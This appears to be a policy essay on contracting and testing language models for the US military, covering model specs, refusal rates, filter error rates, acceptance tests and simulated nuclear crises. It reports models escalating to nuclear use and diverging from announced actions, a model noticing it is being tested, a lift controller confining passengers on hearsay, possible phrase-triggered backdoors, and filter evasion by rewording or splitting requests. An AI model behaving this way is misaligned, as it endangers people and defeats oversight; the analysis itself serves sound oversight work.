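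A medical planner might use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, where M-26-04 probably applies, to ask whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory. US intelligence agencies have disagreed about this for years. In a declassified report of June 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and another agency were undecided. The CIA came to favour the laboratory explanation in January 2025, with low confidence. That April, the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin.

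The model might describe this disagreement or state either explanation as fact. The truth-seeking principle appears to favour describing the disagreement, because the information is incomplete and contradictory. But the principle refers to *reliable* information, so someone has to decide which evidence counts as reliable. An official who accepted the White House's page could judge the cautious answer evasive, while one who trusted the 2023 majority could object that it gave the laboratory theory too much weight. Anex-Ries's worry is fairly concrete here, because the administration that published the page also runs the agencies that would judge the answer.

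A contracting officer can still learn a good deal from the longer list of disclosures in M-26-04 without taking a side on the virus.

| Issue | What the documents can show | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by the developer | A system prompt or filter that mentions the pandemic's origin | Whether the instruction corrects an error or promotes an ideology |
| Foreign influence | Changes made to comply with another government's rules | Whether those changes affect this answer |
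| Even-handedness | The vendor's results on paired political prompts | Whether both explanations deserve equal treatment |
| Sources | A feature that makes the model cite them | Whether they are reliable and support the answer |
| Uncertainty | Scores on ambiguous questions | Whether this question is still open |

Foreign influence is probably the easiest problem to catch. If a developer had adapted its model to Chinese censorship rules, an officer could reject it for this kind of work without knowing any virology. Paired prompts are harder to interpret. A tester might ask for the best evidence for a laboratory leak, then the best evidence for natural exposure, and compare how often the model refuses or hedges. Equal treatment is a fair standard when the evidence is roughly balanced, but a bad one for a question such as whether the pandemic happened at all.

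The department could avoid some of this by asking the model to report who believes what:

> When a user asks about an issue on which US intelligence agencies have published differing assessments, the system shall give each agency's latest position, its stated confidence and the date. In acceptance tests, at least 95% of answers shall match the list of published assessments attached to this contract.

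A tester could mark this against the list without deciding where the virus came from. Disclosure would also do little harm, since a supplier that trained its model to reproduce the list accurately would be giving the department what it asked for. The list would need updating whenever an agency changed its assessment, and the agencies could all be wrong. The clause would not help with most questions military analysts ask, such as whether a particular convoy is carrying missiles, because nobody has published an assessment to compare with the answer.

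## Turning a written rule into model behaviour

A clause in a military procurement contract changes what a model does only if people turn the clause into written guidelines, train the model on them, add instructions at deployment, put filters around the model and limit the tools it can use. Some of the clause's meaning is lost at each step.

The profiling clause drafted for the naval base, for example, forbids the department from using the model to compile profiles of people in the United States from commercially acquired data. It exempts people who consented as part of a security clearance or who are named in a court order. The clause binds the department whatever the model does, but both sides may also want the model to decline requests for prohibited profiles.

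### Writing the guideline

Large developers write long documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec combines hard rules that no customer can override, defaults that customers can change, and short examples of good and bad answers in borderline cases. Every instruction has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow OpenAI's rules first, then the company that built the product, then the user.

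The developer would have to rewrite the profiling clause as a guideline for the model. The clause is written for the department, which knows where it got its data. The model receives only rows in a table, so the guideline has to replace "commercially acquired" with something visible in the data, such as "data that appears to come from a broker". The new rule will miss purchased data whose source labels have been removed, and it will wrongly cover some files that the department obtained in other ways. It could also stop a bank from using the model for an ordinary credit check, so the developer would probably put it only in a government version.

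The rule then joins hundreds of others. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, counted 405 rules in the August 2026 version of the Model Spec and searched for pairs that no answer could satisfy together. A language model examined groups of related rules. For each conflict it reported, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and human reviewers confirmed five.

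Five conflicts are not many for a document of that length, but two of them could easily come up in military work. The first is that the model must obey applicable law and also tell the user when it has left something out for legal reasons. It cannot do both if a secrecy law forbids it to mention the omission. The second is that the model should return output without comment when it goes straight into another program, but should also point out false premises. If it is asked only to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", it has to break one of these rules. A system that translates thousands of intercepted messages could run into this constantly, because people often say false things.

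Vague wording is probably a more common problem than outright conflict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) asked five open models whether about 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, they disagreed on more than 85%. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because one dissenter out of five counted as disagreement. Giving all five models the same method of interpretation, adapted from those courts use, generally reduced disagreement on the most disputed rules.

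Courts also use precedents and appeals to keep their readings of a law consistent, and He and colleagues point out that training has no equivalent. Contract drafters could partly make up for this by attaching worked cases. The developer would learn more about the profiling clause from thirty sample requests, each with the agreed answer, than from another paragraph of definitions.

### Training the model on it

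In constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, a model drafts an answer to a difficult request, a copy of the model criticises the draft against a randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises its answer. The developer then trains a new model on the revisions. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle, and the developer uses those choices to reward good answers in further training. The weights therefore change in response to many judgements about examples and do not store the text of the rule. If the judging model applies the rule loosely, the trained model will too.

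OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The company writes the document to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models. A contract that required a model to follow the Model Spec could therefore put the supplier in breach on the first day.

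OpenAI has measured how often its models follow its written rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were simple and everyday, while military users, and anyone trying to deceive them, will ask harder things. A slip in tone also counted as much as a dangerous answer. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often one will fail in service. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar audit of 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements, and found compliance gaps of up to 20% even with each developer's own model as the judge.

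Rules are hardest to apply when two good aims conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers also had three leading models judge whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with the company's Model Spec. Where the five disagreed most, all of them broke the rules in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least, which suggests that the problem often lay in the document itself.

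The judges were not very reliable either. Any two agreed only about 70% of the time. The requests were deliberately difficult, and agreement on routine work would surely be higher. But contract disputes also tend to arise from difficult cases, so a buyer and supplier who each used their own AI judge would often get different verdicts.

A written principle may also change little because the model already follows it, though the principle will still appear to work. *MedConstBench* (2026) compared ten models under four constitutions for medical ethics. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most, while scores for acting in the patient's interest were already high and barely changed.

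### Instructions, filters and tool permissions

After the developer delivers the model, the department or an integrator can add a system prompt. This is an easy way to supply local facts, for example that an office works only on base security and has no authority to investigate residents. But the model interprets the prompt with the same imperfect training. The integrator may write it without showing the developer, and a careless line could switch off a default that the department was relying on. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the research organisation GovAI, leaves open whether companies that deploy or build on a model should publish their own behavioural guidelines. A military buyer could at least require its integrator to hand over the system prompt.

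A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that scores each request or answer and blocks it above some threshold. A filter that scores one request at a time cannot detect surveillance spread across many requests. It might block an analyst's single request for 200,000 profiles but allow a script to request them one by one, because each request would look like an ordinary background check.

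Filters for one danger can also block unrelated work. Xie and colleagues tried to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to look for contradictions in the Model Spec, but the company's restrictions on harmful cyber content blocked most of the requests.

Tool permissions are the most dependable of these controls. A model can reach a database only through a connection that someone has set up, and an administrator can make the connection to purchased records require a court-order number or limit searches to 50 people a day. The connection is ordinary software, so an engineer can inspect it, and a user cannot get past its limits by persuading the model. But it checks only that the user has entered a number, unless someone links it to the court's records. It also cannot restrict the use of a spreadsheet that an analyst pastes into the chat.

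### Facts the model cannot see

Suppose an analyst at a military base gives the model 400 names and a file of phone locations, and asks where each person spends the night. The same request, word for word, is permissible if a court order names those people or if they agreed to checks for a security clearance, but forbidden if they are residents who attended a protest.

More training on the rule would not help here, because the conversation does not contain the information the model needs. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant "rarely knows the user’s full situation, intent, downstream use" or the safeguards that exist elsewhere. If the model asked the analyst for this information, the analyst could answer falsely.

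A model that guesses at missing facts may do worse. In a study by He et al., GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. Earlier passengers had mentioned a lockdown during a deadly epidemic. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model decided, based only on this hearsay, to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety.

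Some legal scholars want developers to build obedience to the law into models. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. They base this on the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law whatever the employer wants. The proposal is sensible for clear cases, but doubtful ones are harder because a model in a chat window usually cannot read the file or call a lawyer, as a staff officer with doubts about an order can.

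The law also relies on concepts that fit people better than software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives intent as an example. OpenAI's March amendment depends on whether the department uses the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, but the model has no access to an official's intentions. The paper also warns that an action can be harmless when a person does it and harmful when an AI system does it at great speed or scale. Anthropic made a similar argument about purchased data. A perfectly law-abiding model would still build the 200,000 profiles if the law allowed them, so training a model to follow the law cannot replace a named prohibition.

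### Why no list covers every case

A drafter cannot solve this by listing every permissible and forbidden situation, and economists have a theory of why. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, writing down even what they do foresee is expensive, and a court may be unable to establish afterwards which situation arose.

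If the answer to the analyst's request depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a court order, whether the people are US citizens and whether the data was bought, there are 1,024 possible combinations. With twenty facts, there are more than a million. Most of these combinations will never occur, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

The more useful part of the theory, which the economist Oliver Hart did much to develop, concerns who decides in cases the contract doesn't cover. Usually the owner of the asset does. A landlord, for example, keeps any rights over the building that the lease doesn't give away. Control over a military model is split between the department, which decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, and the developer, whose training determines how the model responds to requests nobody thought of. When the contract doesn't cover a request, the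 model's training will therefore determine the first response, and any human decision about it will come later.

This makes a procedure for new cases more useful than a longer list. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot cover every case and needs rulings to fill the gaps. A contract could similarly name one official on each side to decide unclear cases within a week, and require each decision to be added to the worked examples in the next version. A list is still useful for requests that come up every day.

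### How often models refuse military questions

Published refusal rates vary so widely that a buyer could use them to support almost any position. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote the questions without AI assistance. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% to 98.2% across the models. The table gives the results for DeepSeek R1, which refused least, and for one model from each of the four companies that agreed in 2025 to build prototypes for the Pentagon.

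| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 95.2% |

A deflection is an answer that changes the subject or stays too general to be useful. The researchers counted blank replies separately because these replies presumably came from filters outside the model. If so, filters accounted for roughly a quarter of the questions on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused or returned nothing.

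These rates do not describe ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions that seemed realistic and common but also likely to provoke a refusal. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. They keep the questions private, so outsiders cannot judge how many of them a model should answer when the user is an anonymous member of the public. All the companies in the table have since released newer models.

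*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions and found almost no refusals. The questions were based on passages from US military manuals on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions, and 15 models refused none. The researchers had removed violent wording to avoid setting off safety filters, and choosing one of three stated answers is a much tamer task than answering a soldier's open question. DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest refusal rate on this test, at 1.3%, but the lowest of the public models on the veterans' questions, so the choice of questions evidently matters at least as much as the choice of model.

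The few refusals tended to be about serious subjects, such as when troops may engage a target and how they must treat detainees. An average can hide this, because a model that answers every question about logistics and refuses every one about detainees may still have an excellent overall score.

Wrong answers were much more common than refusals. The most accurate models averaged 95.4% across the subjects, so they got nearly one question in twenty wrong while refusing hardly any. An officer notices a refusal immediately and can look elsewhere, but a confident mistake about the rules of engagement is harder to spot. Such mistakes would go undetected under a contract that required only a count of refusals.

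### The disease agency and the Pentagon's draft

The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial Claude instead of a government version, were resolved in a fairly routine way, without changing the law or settling who controls AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic and its partners arranged access "appropriate to the CDC’s mission and expertise".

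The government's lawyers nonetheless raised the incident repeatedly in their briefs against Anthropic. The incident is weak evidence that the supplier is untrustworthy, but it is a good reason for buyers to check which version they are getting. A clause could require the supplier to identify the model version and the groups of users it was built for.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted a more general solution. In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. The document was a version, numbered P00003, of OpenAI's prototype agreement. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with that number.

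Both parties deny that the phrase is in force, and OpenAI says it rejected the draft wording, but the government has changed its account of the document. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not the final one. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. OpenAI's contract of 27 February for classified networks has a section under the same heading, but that section's text is all blacked out.

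It is therefore fairly clear that the department wanted the term, but not whether OpenAI ever agreed to it. Both parties deny that it did, which is some evidence, but they could settle the matter by publishing the page.

The phrase would have been a poor requirement even if both had signed it, because "minimal" sets no number and does not separate refusals the department would regret from ones it would want. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards". The department may only have wanted to avoid mistaken refusals. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise drone strikes on enemy combatants, which would make it useless for that part of a military planner's job. The wording fits both readings, and a model that never refused any request would satisfy it.

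### When a safeguard blocks a lawful use

Tillipman asks what happens if OpenAI's filters block something that the contract's "any lawful use" term permits. The filter prevails at that moment, because the user gets no answer. It is harder to say whether OpenAI then has to change the filter.

On Tillipman's reading of Hegseth's January memo, the department would say yes. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the department's terms for GenAI.mil barred OpenAI from imposing restrictions for moral or technical reasons. OpenAI, though, says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards for classified work. Sam Altman sounded less certain when talking to employees. He hoped the company's models would be good enough that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably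 xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Altman was describing bargaining power, which OpenAI could lose if a competitor built a better model.

A contract should not leave this to bargaining power. Its drafters could separate blocks that happen by mistake from blocks that the supplier intends. Both sides want to correct a mistake. An intended block is really a limit on use in technical form, and the department should be able to see it before signing:

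> The supplier shall list the kinds of request that its safeguards are meant to block. If a safeguard blocks a permitted request that is not on the list, the supplier shall correct the fault within ten days if it is in a filter, or in the next version of the model if it is in the model. Blocks on listed kinds of request shall stand until both parties amend the list.

The clause has two deadlines because a company can adjust a filter quickly, but a trained refusal may last until the next model. The clause would not help an officer who needs an answer in 90 seconds, so work that urgent needs a fallback that does not depend on one model. The department might also refuse to sign any list, arguing that only the law should limit it. Even then, it would learn about the supplier's restrictions before an operation instead of during one.

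### What error rates a rule could fix

Suppose a military office sends a model 100,000 requests, of which 100 are impermissible. A filter catches 95% of the impermissible requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. It stops 95 impermissible requests and misses 5, but it also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 permissible ones, or about 21 for every impermissible request it stops. The table compares this setting with a looser and a stricter one, using invented rates.

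| Setting | Impermissible requests caught | Missed | Permissible requests blocked | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 80 | 20 | About 100 | 44% |
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 2% | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 10% | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |

The original filter's share of correct blocks is low mainly because impermissible requests are rare. If 10,000 of the 100,000 requests were impermissible, the same filter would be right in about 84% of its blocks. A rule should not set this share, because it depends on what the department's staff request. A rule can set the other two rates, the share of impermissible requests caught and the share of permissible ones blocked, as long as the contract includes sample requests, marked permissible or impermissible, for the acceptance tests. It has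 to set both, because a filter could meet the first requirement by blocking everything and the second by blocking nothing.

The acceptable error rates depend on what the tool is used for. More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in one week in 2026. If each sent ten requests, a 2% rate of wrongful blocks would stop about 400,000 legitimate requests a week, most of them about paperwork. Many of those users would switch to another model on the portal, so the filter would prevent little. For a tool that searches purchased records about Americans, a 2% rate seems acceptable, because a single prohibited request that the filter misses could cover a whole county. For the same reason, counting missed requests can be misleading.

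A filter with a good catch rate can still fail if a user keeps trying. If every rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried 14 versions would have about an even chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, so a determined user may do better or worse. A rule could require the filter to report repeated blocks to a supervisor, which would catch persistence that no single score shows.

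Some combinations of rates are impossible for any filter. Suppose 10 of the 100 impermissible requests use exactly the same words as 500 permissible ones, like the analyst's 400 names. A filter that lets all 510 through can catch at most 90% of the impermissible requests, while one that blocks them all wrongly blocks at least 500. No supplier could build a filter to meet a contract that required a 95% catch rate and no more than 100 wrongful blocks. The department could make those rates achievable by connecting the filter to facts that only its own staff hold, such as which people a court order names.

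## Testing before acceptance and monitoring after delivery

Error rates written into a contract mean little until someone measures them. The Defense Department can measure some error rates before it accepts a model by giving the model tasks with known answers. Others can be seen only once the model is in use, when users give it tasks that the testers did not foresee.

### Building an acceptance test

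For the target-proposal system, testers would begin with a written description of the use. It should be specific enough for them to know what data to collect and how fast the officers should work. An example is "proposing fixed sites for air strikes from satellite images and intercepted messages, with an officer reviewing each proposal for about 20 minutes"; "intelligence support" is too broad to test. The description should also define a failure and rate its worst consequence. The severity categories in MIL-STD-882E are sufficient for that rating.

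The test cases could come from archived intelligence on sites whose real function later became clear. Famous incidents make poor cases because the model's training data may include them. The cases should match the mix that officers will meet in service. A separate, larger batch should cover rare, dangerous cases, such as a barracks that has become a clinic. Testers have to keep the cases secret from the supplier.

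Marking is easy when testers have planted the answer, such as signs of civilian use that the system must report. For free text, two officers can mark each answer without knowing which version of the model wrote it, and a third can settle disagreements. An AI judge is much faster, but the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed only about 70% of the time on hard requests, so officers should check a sample of its marks.

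The pass mark has to be higher than the requirement, because a model that finds 94% of signs in general can find 95% of a particular sample by luck. To be 95% confident that the system finds at least 95% of signs, testers should require it to find about 962 of 1,000 planted signs. With only 100 planted signs, they would have to require 99. The contract therefore needs to state the number of cases as well as the percentage, and a supplier with a good model should prefer a large test because the pass mark is a lower percentage.

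Tests of the model alone leave out the officers who will use it, whose review is supposed to catch its mistakes. Suppose testers mix 50 faulty target proposals with 1,000 sound ones, and officers working at a wartime pace approve 20 of the 50. Their review catches 60% of the errors. If the model names a protected site once in 1,000 proposals, about 1 proposal in 2,500 would name a protected site and still be approved. This estimate holds only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the model's own. The model's may well be harder, because a fluent report looks complete even when it omits a nearby playground.

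Each new version of the model needs the same test again, and an unchanged average score can hide new failures. Two versions can both score 95% on 1,000 cases while the new one fails 30 cases that the old one got right. An officer who had learned where the old model was weak would be watching for the wrong mistakes. Testers should compare the versions case by case and tell users what has changed. A new system prompt or data source can alter behaviour as much as a new model can, so those changes need at least a partial retest.

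### What the Pentagon does now

The clearest public evidence of how the Pentagon tests a language model comes from its testing of Claude. The department and the cloud provider compare each new version's answers with baselines and human responses. Comparing the model with people is sensible, because the alternative is usually a human analyst, who may be tired. But the number of prompts, the pass marks and the results do not appear to be public.

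The government barely mentioned this process when it defended its exclusion of Anthropic. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude could "drift" (get worse as Anthropic introduced new data) and contain hidden biases or back doors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record did not discuss the department's ability to test each model before deployment, or why such tests would miss drift or bias.

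The court's findings are a good answer to the concern about drift, since a deployed model does not change. Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only when it meets a certain phrase, and testers who never typed that phrase would not see the misbehaviour. But this risk applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

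The Pentagon has also tested models with the people who would use them. In a pilot whose results it published in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts used three language models to summarise clinical notes and answer medical questions. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A pilot like this is a good way to learn what the formal test should include, but the count doesn't give a failure rate, because participants were looking for problems instead of sampling ordinary work.

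The Defense Department has limited capacity for testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons, to 46 people, about half its previous size. The office was never set up to examine a new language model every few weeks, but it has much of the department's experience in designing honest tests.

### The strategy memo and the waiver board

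Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo made it harder to insist on tests. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the Department of War must eliminate, along with security authorisations, contracting and hiring policies. He also made his 30-day target for fielding newly released models a primary criterion for future purchases. A supplier that asks for more time to test could therefore be less likely to win a contract.

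The memo's Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board, so the official who negotiated with Anthropic over permitted uses also oversees waivers of tests. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks". If the team cannot remove an obstacle, it can go to the deputy secretary. The department does not appear to have published any of its decisions.

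The board can waive test requirements set by policy, but not those set by law. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production, but a subscription to a language model is not such a programme. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models and a team to assess them, with a deadline in 2027. Until that framework exists, most test requirements for general-purpose models are probably policy, so the board can waive them. Directive 3000.09 is also policy, although Congress has asked to be told when the department waives it.

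A testing requirement is slightly more secure in a contract. The published part of OpenAI's agreement calls for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" under realistic conditions before the department deploys AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. If that sentence creates a duty, the department cannot drop it without OpenAI's consent, whatever the board decides. But the sentence opens with "Per DoD Directive 3000.09", so a government lawyer could argue that it only describes the directive and no longer applies if the directive's requirements are changed or waived.

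Hegseth has a reasonable argument for speed. If a developer replaces its model every three months, a six-month test will end after the tested model has gone out of use. He wants "continuous field experimentation", with operators trying new tools and sending feedback within days. Field use also has an advantage over a laboratory test because operators try the tools on their actual work.

Operators will report refusals and slow answers far more reliably than confident errors, and the measures that Hegseth ordered would also tend to miss those errors. He asked for metrics on speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission, and for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, but not for a measure of reliability. The usage metric would favor a system that officers trust too much.

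*Governance as a "Blocker"* also criticizes the memo for turning oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials have to negotiate, and for giving contracting officers no method for judging objectivity. The first criticism is more important because officials now have to explain the delay if they want to run a test, but may have to explain very little if they skip it.

A rule could reverse that burden without forbidding waivers:

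> No version of the model shall enter service until it has passed the acceptance tests. If an official waives a test, the department shall record the official's name and the reason. The waiver shall lapse after 30 days or when the next version enters service, whichever comes first.

This would allow an emergency waiver but prevent it from becoming permanent because nobody ran the test. It would work badly as a negotiated term, because the supplier gets its product into service sooner when the department waives a test and so has little reason to enforce the clause. It belongs in a regulation or, better, in a statute that the board cannot waive.

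Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a statute in June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to "high-consequence" uses, which include recommending targets for lethal operations. A senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to confirm in writing that the department had completed realistic testing (with adversarial conditions where feasible), documented the known failure modes, and arranged continuous monitoring. The bill sets no pass marks, which is sensible for a statute.

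Gillibrand's bill is weak on replacement models. It would require the department to notify Congress 15 days before it first deploys a category of application, so putting a new model in an existing targeting system would not trigger another notice. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee the day she introduced it.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a system completes *n* independent trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing all *n* without failure. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

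Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That standard is reasonable for the target-proposal system, because even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a list of 13,000 targets would contain about one protected site.

A test that allows no failures can also reject models that meet the requirement. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Testers can reject fewer such models by allowing a few failures and running more trials. Every row below gives the same 95% confidence that the true rate is under 1 in 10,000.

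| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% | Nearly 100% |

Whether the testing fits into 30 days depends mainly on how much human work each trial needs. Computers can run 30,000 prompts in a day, and software can mark planted answers. If an officer has to spend five minutes on each answer, marking takes 2,500 hours, which is a month of full-time work for about 14 officers. Writing 30,000 cases at two hours each would take much longer, about 30 person-years.

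The department can reuse the test cases, however, so although it can't meet the 30-day target for the first model, it could plausibly do so for the second. It would have to replace some cases each time, because suppliers respond to feedback from the tests, and a case is no longer a fair test of a model that has been corrected on it. The 30 days also have to include the security review, which leaves less time for testing.

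A contract that requires a number of trials should specify that they be separate cases, because a model that misreads one wording of a case will probably misread many of the others. Suppose a tester writes 300 cases and has software reword each one 100 times, producing 30,000 trials. Statisticians adjust for the overlap by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of rewordings and *r* is the correlation between their results. If the correlation is 0.5, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 594 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

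Most office work requires none of this. A tool that drafts travel forms can fail once in 100 attempts without hurting anyone, and 300 trials without a failure are enough to support that rate. The memo sets one deadline for both office work and targeting, but the department could field office tools within 30 days and hold the same model back from targeting until the longer test is complete.

### When real use differs from the tests

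The 3/*n* bound applies only when cases in the field resemble those in the test and occur in the same proportions. Suppose the 30,000 clean trials included 300 sites that had changed function in the past month. The bound for those sites alone is 3/300, or 1%. If a war begins and half of all sites have recently changed function because people are fleeing and armies are moving, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%. Even if the testing was done correctly, that is 50 times the 0.01% bound calculated from all 30,000 trials.

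Testers can reduce this problem by reporting a separate bound for each kind of case, but they cannot remove it, because they have to guess which kinds will matter. An enemy makes the guess harder by looking for inputs that fool the system and then using them repeatedly. Against such an enemy, the system has no fixed failure rate that more trials would reveal.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses sometimes included comments that a scenario looked like a test. The department can help reduce this problem by using realistic files in tests and by occasionally adding test cases to live work, clearly marked in the records so that no one acts on them.

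### Models in simulated crises

Experiments with simulated wars give some idea of how much small changes in conditions can affect a model's behavior. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each model led a nuclear-armed state. On every turn, it announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement.

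At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although full-scale strategic attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give way, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a tester who used only open-ended scenarios would have greatly underestimated its tendency to escalate. Vincent cites other research in which AI decision aids leaned towards rapid escalation under time pressure.

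Twenty-one games is a small sample. If the games were independent, nuclear use in 20 of them would be compatible with a true rate from about 76% to nearly 100%. The sample is enough to show that nuclear use was common in these games, but comparisons between individual models are much less reliable.

Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) used more data but a simpler task. In their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, seven models chose responses to 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B tended to recommend more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain in comparable situations. A general test of accuracy would not detect that tendency, and a planning staff that switched suppliers could get more aggressive advice without knowing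 it.

Inconsistency is probably a bigger everyday problem than aggression. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth had five models write plans in their own words for a simulated crisis. They asked the same questions repeatedly and scored how far the answers differed in meaning. All five models answered identical questions with materially different recommendations. For most of them, rewording a question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the randomness in how a model picks its words. Two staff officers working from the same intelligence and using the same model might therefore brief their commander differently because they worded their questions differently.

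It would matter less if officers treated the answers as one opinion among several. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries and measured how readily they changed their answers to follow advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the effect may differ in size among trained officers. But a short introductory course could plausibly move staff from slight distrust to relying on AI too much, which is worth checking before a service trains everyone that way.

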